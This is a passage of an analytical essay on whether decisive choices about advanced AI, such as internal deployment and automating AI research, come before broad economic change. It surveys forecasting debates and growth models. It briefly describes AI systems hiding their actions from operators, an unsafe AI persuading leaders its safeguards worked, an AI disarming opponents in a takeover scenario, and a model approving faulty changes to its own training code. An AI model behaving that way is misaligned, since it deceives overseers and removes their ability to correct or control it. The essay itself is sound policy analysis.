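# Are the Decisive Choices About Advanced AI Made Before the Economy Visibly Changes?

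## The question and what would count as an answer

Frontier companies are those that develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They sell systems that write text and software, answer questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. They also use these systems themselves, and AI research is one of their main uses. Employees hand coding, experiments and part of the analysis to existing models in order to build better ones.

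People came to judge electricity and the computer by their effects on work, prices and growth, and many will judge AI the same way. That is sensible for most purposes. But if the people who build AI settle how it will behave, who controls it and how fast it develops before the economy visibly changes, anyone who waits for economic effects before acting will be too late to change much.

The order of events also affects when governments should act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose measures that do nothing or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. If the economy changes before the important choices about AI come up, waiting does fairly little harm. If it changes afterwards, policymakers who waited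 will get the evidence too late to do much with it.

### From research idea to released model

Work on a new model starts with research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the write-up of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides this work roughly by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Researchers test many ideas on a small model first, because a full-sized training run is too expensive to risk on an untested idea.

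Developers then train the model. They collect and filter vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed this data to the model, a network whose internal connection strengths, or weights, adjust as it processes the examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, testing the model between rounds until it meets their specification. They then combine the model with other software, such as web access and filters for harmful requests, and deploy the resulting system, often to the company's own researchers first and to customers later. After release, the company monitors the system for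 problems and updates it.

Outsiders mostly see a model's release. Well before then, managers have divided the company's chips among experiments, the next large training run and paying customers. Staff have picked the behaviour that post-training rewards, and the company has decided how bad a test result must be to delay a launch. It has also made a decision that is easy to overlook, about what the new model may do inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how an internal system can have permission to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, sometimes in a version that complies with any request.

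When a company releases a model publicly, outsiders can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and rivals, whether or not the company wants them to. Outsiders know only what the company tells them about models it uses internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list facts they would like companies to report, including how long internal models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Some companies volunteer such facts, but there is no standard procedure for reporting them.

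Models used internally also feed back into research by writing code, generating training data and helping to grade outputs for their successors, so a decision about how to use this year's model is partly a decision about next year's. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it". The same holds in an "intelligence explosion", the most extreme scenario that researchers discuss, in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an extremely rapid series of decisions to train and deploy more capable systems, so one can still ask who makes those decisions and when.

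### The main terms

Automation of AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing AI, which includes writing code, running experiments, choosing directions and checking results. It comes in degrees. A company where models write all the code but people choose every experiment has automated much of the engineering but little of the science. Toner and colleagues use the phrase more broadly to mean any use of AI that speeds up AI research, which would include a good autocomplete tool. Two people can therefore agree that automation is far along and mean quite different things.

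Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI system within its own operations, often before or instead of releasing it. Kwon and Casper restrict the term to systems available only inside the developer. Charnock and colleagues reject that restriction because a model can do sensitive work on its successors while customers use it too. Under the narrow definition, such a model stops counting as internally deployed on the day it is released, even though its work inside the company has not changed. The narrow definition is useful for measuring how far the best secret model is ahead of the best public one, but the wider definition is better for asking who shapes future systems.

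A decisive choice is a decision about building or using AI that later actors cannot reverse, or can reverse only with great difficulty. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example, since the developer cannot recall them once other people have copies. Most other cases are less clear. A company can undo a training decision by training again, which takes some months and a great deal of computing, but this becomes much harder once customers, other software and successor models depend on the result. Whether a decision counts as decisive can therefore depend on how long it has been in place.

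The point of no return is the moment after which people who want to change the outcome of AI development have lost most of their power to do so. The term comes from *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argues that this point could fall years before or after world output accelerates. He expects influence to dwindle over an extended period rather than disappear in a single day. Unlike a decisive choice, the point of no return could be reached without anyone choosing it, through many small delegations to AI systems that are each reversible on their own.

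Broad economic transformation means a change due to AI large enough to show in economy-wide output, productivity or employment, beyond spending on AI itself. Such a change follows a new capability after a diffusion lag, the time between a technology being able to do something and the economy widely using it for that. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on rival pictures of AI progress, describes the steps in this lag. Somebody invents a method, somebody turns it into a product, people and firms adopt the product, and then organisations, laws and habits change to make proper use of it. The last step can be slow. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares it with the electrification of factories, where owners had to change how they organised production.

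### Three claims that people run together

"AI will race ahead of the economy" can mean at least three things. The capability claim is that AI becomes very capable before the economy changes. The timing claim is that companies or governments make the decisive choices before the economy changes. The lock-in claim is that those choices can no longer be reversed by the time the economy changes. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported all three.

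An invented company, Northfield, makes the difference easier to see.

| Year | What happens | Growth in national productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | A Northfield model does most of the company's research engineering. The company keeps it private. | 1.5% |
| 2032 | The next model outperforms experts at most desk work, and Northfield releases it. Inside, managers let it approve changes to its own training code. | 1.5% |
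| 2033 | Staff discover that the model has approved faulty changes. Northfield restores human approval and retrains, losing four months. | 1.5% |
| 2035 | Firms everywhere have reorganised around AI, and clerical employment falls. | 3% |
| 2037 | After an election fought over AI, the legislature lets AI systems direct the training of their successors. Within a few years nobody can practically withdraw the permission. | 3% |

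Here the capability claim is true by a margin of three years. The timing claim is false, because elected officials who had lived with the technology made the lasting choice in public in 2037. The lock-in claim is also false, because when productivity jumped in 2035, Northfield had done nothing that couldn't be fixed, and its one serious mistake had set it back four months.

If the 2033 row is changed so that nobody notices the faulty approvals, the model goes on approving its own training code, and Northfield's engineers slowly lose their understanding of how the process works. In this version, they could still take back control in 2035 by accepting a half-year delay, but by 2039 they could not. The timing claim is now true, but the lock-in claim is still false because voters alarmed by the 2035 figures have about four years to act. If the engineers instead lose that understanding in 2034,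 all three claims are true.

The productivity column is the same in every version up to 2035. We can use economic statistics to date the transformation, but not to tell which of these worlds we are in. The other two claims don't depend on the capability claim either. A company could publish the weights of a middling model, or a government could build a whole defence system around one, and be unable to reverse the decision.

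### Visible to whom

Staff at a frontier company can see a change in their own work long before anyone else does, often while using a model the public has not heard of. But their view is partial, since an engineer may feel much faster even if the company's research is not moving much faster.

Investors come next. Share prices depend on expected profits, so they can move on a rumour, a demonstration or a revenue forecast. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note on tracking AI's effects, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) treat the gap between responsive financial markets and slower output and employment data as something to watch in itself. A rise in share prices is evidence of what investors believe, and investors have been early, late and wrong about earlier technologies.

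Statisticians measure AI's effect on the economy through surveys and accounts, which take time and miss some effects. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so when AI makes a service cheaper, the fall in price can distort measured output. AI can also be one of many inputs to a product without being recorded separately. An economy could therefore change somewhat before the change becomes visible.

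Voters see prices, job adverts, their children's prospects and the data centre at the edge of town. They may react before the change shows up in the statistics, for instance to layoffs in one well-known industry. They may also react well after, because an employer who quietly stops hiring makes less news than one who fires people. The definition of broad economic transformation above uses the statisticians' standard, which is the easiest to check. The voters' standard probably matters more for politics, and the two could be met years apart.

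### Why a data-centre boom is not yet a transformation

AI companies can move national statistics just by spending money. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians add consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtract imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and GDP rises by $4 billion. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) trace AI spending through the American accounts this way in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They also warn that the accounts rarely show AI separately, because it is included in wider categories such as software and computer equipment.

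At this stage nobody has become more productive by using AI. Once the data centre opens, it sells computing. Sales to households and foreign customers enter GDP directly, while sales to domestic firms count as an input to whatever those firms produce. Even then, the revenue shows that customers are paying, but not how much more they get done. Carpinelli and colleagues leave AI's effects on productivity and employment out of their paper because they consider it too early to assess them reliably. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) also distinguishes the investment boom, which already affects GDP, from an effect on productivity that economists still debate.

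Even a very large boom in AI investment doesn't count as the transformation in question, because the spending is a bet on what AI will do. People certainly notice the boom, which moves electricity bills, construction wages and pension funds. But a railway through empty country also raises GDP while crews are laying track, whether or not any traffic ever comes. The spending does affect the order of events in another way, since it buys the chips on which companies run their research.

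### What evidence would favour each order

Soto and colleagues describe the sequence that economists associate with general-purpose technologies. Capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, then productivity and employment respond. Decisive choices could come at any point in this sequence. To identify when the last stage begins, they suggest watching for a sustained change in the job market for groups exposed to AI, for investment accompanied by productivity gains, and for productivity in heavily exposed industries diverging from productivity in other industries. The third sign needs careful interpretation because industries such as information and finance may follow a different trend for reasons unrelated to AI.

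If those signs appeared while people still directed AI research and companies released their best models promptly, that would support the view that the economy changes first. So would evidence that models improve mainly through use in real workplaces, because progress would then depend on that use, and outsiders would see each advance as it happened. Second Thoughts contrasts this picture with one in which a laboratory develops superhuman AI in relative isolation.

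The opposite order would gain support if, while the economic signs were still absent, research sped up markedly inside the companies, the gap between the best internal model and the best public one grew longer, and people reviewed a shrinking share of the decisions about new models. It would gain more support if particular choices from that period could be traced into later systems. Flat productivity figures alone favour neither order, because they are consistent both with AI transforming research inside the companies and with AI being less useful than its makers hoped.

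Showing that a choice is locked in takes separate evidence, and the best evidence is an attempt to reverse it. When a company withdraws a model, restores human review or abandons a training method, one can ask how long the reversal took, how much money and effort it required, and whether anyone outside the company could have forced it. The same questions apply to reversing what the research organisation Apollo Research calls a handoff, in which a company delegates research work, review and decisions to AI agents. If nobody has tried to reverse a choice, one can only guess how hard it would be.

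Some of this evidence will be hard to interpret even when it exists. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants who expected rapid automation and participants who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's facts. If a model struggles with a mouse and keyboard, for example, those expecting a plateau see proof of limited intelligence, while those expecting rapid automation see a software problem that will soon be fixed. Dated forecasts that people commit to in advance are harder to explain away. Silence from the companies is also weak evidence because, as Chan and colleagues note, substantial automation of AI research could take place without anyone outside seeing it.

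## Arguments about which comes first

People argued about this order of events years before there was much evidence either way. They usually framed the question around "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being a useful tool to being far more capable than any person. They disagreed about whether the world economy would speed up during that period or only at the end of it.

### Weaker AI arrives first and people put it to work

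The best-known argument that the economy will change first comes from *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, which is just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano calls his scenario a slow takeoff, but everyone would notice four years of 19% growth.

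The argument goes like this:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect on growth and on military power.
3. Some years will pass between the two, so people will have time to use the weaker one.
4. The most powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that AI has already visibly changed.

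In a passage quoted in a forum discussion of Eli Dourado's *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Christiano supposes that the weaker AI might produce 50% growth a year. He expects growth to take years, rather than months or decades, to rise from there to 100% a year.

Hardly anyone denies that a weaker version comes first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI since the early 2000s, goes through the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) and grants the point, but thinks little follows from it. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced no useful power. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10% of our effect on the world.

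Christiano had already addressed the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build cities, so that ability could stay near zero and then jump. Engineers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage, so in his view its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that the jump is still evidence about minds, because a fairly small change to a chimp-like brain produced one that could work out nuclear physics, which natural selection had never prepared any animal to do. If AI developers stumble on a similar change, AI's usefulness could jump regardless of what they were aiming for.

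These examples show that a near miss can be almost worthless, but they don't show that this is true of AI. An almost self-sustaining reactor generates nothing, but an assistant that writes almost correct code still saves a programmer time. Christiano's argument seems stronger than Yudkowsky's for ordinary desk work. Yudkowsky's point is stronger for abilities that have a threshold. He notes that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, while one that can hide everything does not.

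Yudkowsky also doubts that people would get to use the weaker AI in time. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. He expects world output to stay on trend until an AI is powerful enough to bypass the institutions that slow everyone else down. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises a similar concern, that governments may keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine, so very strong AI tools could exist without making everybody rich. Many industries have no such gatekeeper, but Christiano's criterion covers all of world output, so if rules kept AI out of half the economy, the other half would have to triple in four years for the total to double.

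The criterion can fail even without barriers, if AI grows fast enough. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through the case in which AI output simply adds to human output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total had risen from 1.01 to 2, and a little growth in human output would complete the earlier doubling. Christiano's prediction just comes true. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 0.5 to 2 and the total from 1.5 to 3. The total had grown by only half over the preceding four years, so the prediction fails even though AI output grew at a steady rate.

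Growth that abrupt has little precedent. In a survey for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found one between about 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another in the millennia before that. The recovery after 1300 comes close but doesn't qualify. Economic history therefore mildly supports Christiano's view, though the estimates of ancient output are very rough.

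Even if he is right, his criterion concerns only the order in which two growth rates occur. People could still make the decisive choices before either doubling begins.

### Influence could run out before growth picks up

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, centres his argument on that gap. He says more capable AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, meaning a noticeably higher rate for the whole world, such as 9% a year or more. But the two might come from different capabilities and after different delays. Suppose that in year *G* AI gains the abilities that could speed up the world economy, and that these take *g* years to spread widely enough to do so. Suppose also that in year *P* it gains the abilities that could bring about a point of no return, and that these take *p* years to have that effect. The point of no return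 comes first whenever *P* + *p* is less than *G* + *g*.

Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the point of no return will coincide with visible economic change. They have to show that the two depend on closely related capabilities and follow them after similar delays. This is a good reason to doubt that we can date the point of no return from growth statistics, but it doesn't establish which comes first, because uncertainty about the capabilities and delays could favor either order. To argue that the point of no return will probably come first, Kokotajlo needs more specific reasons, and he offers a list of scenarios.

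| Route to a point of no return | Why world output may not have moved yet |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | The important skills arrive together, so AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well. |
| Political or military takeover | An AI costing $1 million a day could guide a political faction. Replacing ordinary workers requires AI that costs less than they do. |
| Neutralising critics | An unsafe AI only has to persuade leaders that its safeguards worked. |
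| People using AI as a tool | A company or government that dismisses the risks uses its AI to win the argument. |
| Hoarding | Rival powers keep their best AI research off the market. |
| Persuasion tools | Public reasoning deteriorates until society can no longer solve the problems AI creates. |
| Catastrophe | Causing a global disaster may be easier or quicker than speeding up the world economy. |
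| Research "sonic boom" | Research tools improve so fast that dangerous systems exist before earlier inventions have spread. |

His ninth entry is "unknown unknowns". He is right that a long list makes it more likely that at least one route is real, but the routes aren't independent, and someone could write a list for the opposite order. His argument depends mostly on his claim about delays. Transforming the economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which takes time, while a seizure of power can be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

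The routes also differ in where the decisive moment would happen. Neutralising critics, a dismissive developer and the research boom would depend largely on choices inside frontier companies. Persuasion tools would do their damage in public, and hoarding on the scale Kokotajlo imagines would involve governments. He could therefore be right that the point of no return comes before growth even if the companies' internal decisions do not cause it.

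Kokotajlo's argument is also compatible with Christiano's criterion. In one of his scenarios, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and works with a leading company to build an AI as capable as a person. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it barely affects the economy, but it is clever enough to disarm its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. Output then grows in stages as costs fall, doubling in four years before it doubles in one, so Christiano's forecast comes true, but too late to be useful.

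In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the public is thoroughly alarmed while economic growth is still 3%. Weaker AI is very profitable, and its smaller failures have served as warnings, but it hasn't spread far enough to raise world output. Lawmakers in this scenario would have good reason to act before the economic figures changed. He thinks such warnings, public awareness of risk, and the number and variety of leading AI projects are better things to track than growth.

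The responses to the essay mostly concern the delays. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote one of the main arguments on the other side, strengthened Kokotajlo's case in a comment. He quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first because adapting to them is costly. A similar initial drop with AI would lengthen *g*.

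Kokotajlo's historical example held up less well. He argued that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it was too late for anyone else to change that. Yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend and did not pick up much until about 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already abnormal by then. The British population had been growing by 0.14% a year. At that rate, the world's population would have multiplied 4,000 times between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while the usual estimates are closer to 50 times. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported him less than he had thought. The exchange also suggests watching the leading countries or industries, since a world average can hide an acceleration that has already begun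 in one place.

Christiano remained unconvinced by the essay as a whole. In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano's main reason was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. People could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but stood by the essay, and still thought most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios where the point of no return comes before the economy speeds up. Christiano's reply addresses only part of the delay, because a firm can receive a new model overnight and still take years to reorganise around it. The reply is stronger for tasks that need no reorganising, such as drafting routine code.

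### Whether ordinary jobs go before research jobs

Barnett later wrote with Ege Erdil about which jobs AI will take over first. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, they reject the idea that AI will change the world mainly by speeding up research and development.

Erdil and Barnett begin with how much research has contributed to growth so far. American output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About 0.8 points of that was total factor productivity, the part that extra equipment and labour cannot explain. Government statisticians credit research by private firms with about 0.2 points. Publicly funded research is a much smaller effort with wider benefits, and Erdil and Barnett assume it adds about the same amount. On these figures, research accounts for 0.4 of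 the 1.9 points, or about a fifth.

Additional capital per worker accounts for about half of the growth in output per worker. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research, which is in line with capital contributing about five times as much to growth as private research does. Adding labour would raise output the most. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of 1% more research. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they doubt, its effect would be only half that of labour.

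This is a strong argument about where AI's economic value will come from. To reach a conclusion about order, Erdil and Barnett add that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs. They go through 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, including handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, and judge that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. They expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it can do a researcher's whole job, so its effects will be "diffuse and salient". They think people will have lived through several waves of job losses, and changed their minds about AI, before growth becomes explosive.

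Medical scientists are a poor comparison for AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers. But Erdil and Barnett mention obstacles that apply to both, such as keeping a long project on course and using ordinary software. Some of these obstacles have since shrunk because frontier systems now carry out long computer tasks with little supervision.

Critics answer that AI research is likely to be among the first jobs that AI takes over. Few laws require a human to do it. AI companies understand this work better than any other, and they have years of their own code and experiments to train on. Their researchers are expensive, so even an expensive AI could be worth using instead. Failures also matter less in research than in a job like surgery, which has to be done reliably every time, because one good idea can make up for many bad experiments. AI companies also choose what to automate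 first, so their expectation that research will be automated early may help bring that about.

There is already some evidence for this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025, though the company says no AI can yet develop its own successor unaided. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress. The two might diverge because, according to Epoch AI, researchers need computing time for experiments as well as ideas, and more of one may not make up for a shortage of the other. In American manufacturing, firms can substitute machines for workers only to a limited degree. Erdil and Barnett calculate that if the same limit applied to AI research, a boom on a fixed stock of chips would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate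 of the limit for AI research itself.

Critics also have a reply that accepts Erdil and Barnett's figures. Automating shops and offices might add more to national income than automating research on chips, cyberattacks and weapons, but a government worried about its rivals may care more about the research because of the power it brings. A technology responsible for a small part of growth can still determine who controls the rest, so the timing claim could be true even if Erdil and Barnett are right about nearly everything they measure.

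### Whether a company can do it alone

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon take over AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that companies lack the data to let them practise most things. The internet contains a vast amount of code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. For example, there are many books about winning elections but no complete record of the steps involved in winning one. Learning more from each example doesn't help a model where there are no examples. He thinks simulation doesn't help either, because researchers inside a company can't check a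 simulated skill against reality, and because some of the information doesn't exist until customers or voters respond to something. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test.

Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most skills through slow and expensive use in the real world, and that the growing policy interest in internal deployment "may well be misplaced". If Reed is right, outsiders would see each new ability as it developed, and the organisations that hold data about real work would have more bargaining power than they realise.

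Reed calls part of this argument a guess, and it seems most persuasive for skills such as negotiation and management, where results come slowly and depend on other people. But the companies already have customers to learn from, and the amount of use needed to teach a model a new skill may be far too small to show up in national statistics. So even if Reed is right that deployment has to come before superintelligence, the economy doesn't have to be broadly transformed first.

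A decisive choice also doesn't require superintelligence. In the Northfield example, the trouble starts when managers let a model approve changes to its own training code. Such a model has to be good at programming and AI research, the skills Reed expects companies to automate first. His argument counts against stories in which an AI emerges from a data centre able to outwit everyone at everything, but much less against the worry that a company gradually stops understanding its own work.

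### Slow adoption as a reason for calm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also focus on deployment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the term doesn't mean unimportant.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the core argument that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to an effect on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Individuals, firms and governments can therefore influence the outcome at many points along the way. On this view, the important choices are spread across thousands of institutions and many years, and what happens inside a few companies matters much less.

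There is good evidence that adoption is slow. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank cite an early estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but also another that they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Radiology is a favourite example because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and Prospect reports that it employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Old systems can also survive long after people know they need replacing. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology.

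A laboratory breakthrough wouldn't refute them, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. They barely discuss recursive self-improvement, because an AI that improves its own design still can't remove the need for customers, permissions and reorganised firms. According to a review on the law-scholarship site Jotwell, their view implies that safety laws aimed now at the catastrophic harms of very general AI would be premature and would probably target the wrong problems.

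But slow adoption does not by itself show that the important choices come late. In Kokotajlo's terms, it makes *g* larger, which gives a point of no return more time to arrive first. The reassurance has to come from Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument. They say this is largely separate from their economic argument, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. They think keeping AI under control isn't especially hard and doesn't require first solving the problem of giving it the right values. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, points out that their account of how people and AI will divide the work excludes superintelligent AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an incoherent idea in its usual form.

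Internal deployment is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly. A company that uses a model for its own research has deployed it, and almost none of the usual obstacles apply. The company has no customers to win over, its staff are enthusiastic, and few outsiders have a say, so the diffusion lag can be a matter of days. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that such a model has no power over hospitals or armies until those institutions adopt it, which is a serious problem for scenarios of sudden takeover. That reply is weaker for decisions about how models are trained and who checks them, because a hospital can refuse a model but has little chance to inspect how the company built it.

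### The premises in dispute

Kokotajlo agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption is slow, but he draws the opposite lesson from it. Christiano's forecast requires fast adoption, because it depends on firms making full use of one generation of AI before a much better one replaces it. One could test this by comparing the time between major improvements in AI with the time firms take to reorganise around them. If improvements keep arriving faster than firms can absorb them, his forecast is unlikely to hold, even if each new model is only slightly better than the last.

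Kokotajlo disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether anything irreversible can happen before AI is widely used. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the surrounding institutions to keep AI in check. Kokotajlo thinks that a few people, or a single AI with access to those people, could do lasting damage while most institutions carry on as before. The best evidence on this question would be attempts to take authority back from AI models used internally.

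Erdil and Barnett disagree with their critics about whether AI takes over AI research before most other desk work. This is the easiest dispute to check, because companies can measure how much of their research AI does and statisticians can look for job losses in other occupations. Reed would dispute what automating AI research early leads to. The test of his view is whether models that companies improve mainly through automated research also get better at unrelated work without new customer data.

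The writers say much less about how long people could still reverse a bad decision. Kokotajlo includes irreversibility in his definition of the point of no return, Christiano's criterion doesn't cover it, and Narayanan and Kapoor trust institutions to adapt as problems appear. Yet the lock-in claim and much of the case for acting early depend on how long bad decisions stay reversible.

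## What growth models say about the order

Christiano, Kokotajlo and their critics argued mostly in words. Economists have since turned part of the dispute into equations, using growth theory. Their models help answer whether AI research could keep speeding up on its own or would need the rest of the economy to speed up with it. They don't show which decisions people can reverse, so they can't be used to date a decisive choice.

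### A loop that leaves out the economy

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing a company needs to train a model to a given standard. The computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on its basic training task fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Each link in the model has an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more improvements, the elasticity is 0.5.

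Growth in efficiency accelerates if a 1% higher level of efficiency leads to more than 1% more improvement a year (an elasticity above 1), and fades if it leads to less. If efficiency is 100 and improves by 10 a year, it is growing at 10%. At 200, it has to improve by 20 a year to keep growing at 10%, and by more than 20 to speed up. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a 1% higher level leads to much less than 1% more improvement, because people make the easy discoveries first, and steady progress has taken ever more researchers.

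AI adds a second route. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help to find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. To get its strength, they multiply the elasticities of its two links, and they add the result to the direct effect of existing efficiency on new improvements. There is a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs, if

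*s* + (*h* × *k*) > 1

Here *s* is the direct effect, *h* is how strongly improvements respond to more capable models, and *k* is how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms. With invented numbers, if *s* is 0.4, *h* is 0.2 and *k* is 2, the total is 0.8 and each burst of progress dies down. If models become twice as helpful to researchers, so that *h* is 0.4, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates with the same staff and chips.

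This condition does not include economic output. More capable AI raises output in the model, but in the basic version output has no effect on research. Research could therefore accelerate while the economy doesn't, though this doesn't make it likely. This reasoning also takes as given the chips a company already has.

### When only some abilities accelerate

The basic model treats capability as one thing. Cunningham and colleagues then split it into narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which help with economically valuable work in general. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the core loop.

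Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much each efficiency gain still improves them. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed, but a given efficiency gain improved AI's performance in ordinary jobs only a fifth as much as before, broad capabilities would improve at two-fifths of their old rate.

This could happen because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, but not whether a manager handled a dispute well. Reed's argument about missing practice data, from the previous section, also applies here. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They expect it would extend to software and mathematics, so it would have some economic effects, but very uneven ones. They also warn that the acceleration may not stay narrow. A narrow system used to improve benchmark scores might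 discover a way of learning from very few examples, which would help with everything.

### A company can pay for the loop without moving GDP

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. In reality, better AI earns or attracts money, which buys the chips and data that produce still better AI. This economic feedback loop might seem to make the wider economy relevant again.

A feedback loop in which output pays for more computing can run with little visible change in the economy, because the output can be a single company's revenue as well as a country's GDP. If a company's annual revenue rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, it can afford perhaps ten times as much computing, but the extra $90 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of world output, which is over $100 trillion. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that loops of this kind are already running. The money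 can also come from investors, who can pay for chips now if they expect AI to transform the economy in 2035. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that investors still pay for most of the spending.

In the full model, the economic loops add to the strength of the core loop, and research could accelerate if their combined strength exceeds 1. This could happen even if neither the core loop nor the economic loops were strong enough alone.

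A company can triple its spending every year for a few years while it is small, but spending of $1 trillion a year, tripling annually, would exceed today's world output in just over four years. Long before that, the company would bid up the price of chips, electricity and engineers. Further growth in its spending would then depend on growth in the economy. Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, describes the danger as running "out of GDP".

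### Putting numbers into the core loop

To see how strong the core loop is today, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into three quantities that someone could in principle measure. There is a self-sustaining acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

One estimate of the return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the stock of chips for experiments, so the estimated return is about 1.

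For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's general ability, computed from many benchmarks. The score rises by about 6.5 points when the computing used to train a model grows by a factor of 2.7. They assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more computing, so they put the response of capability at about 6.5.

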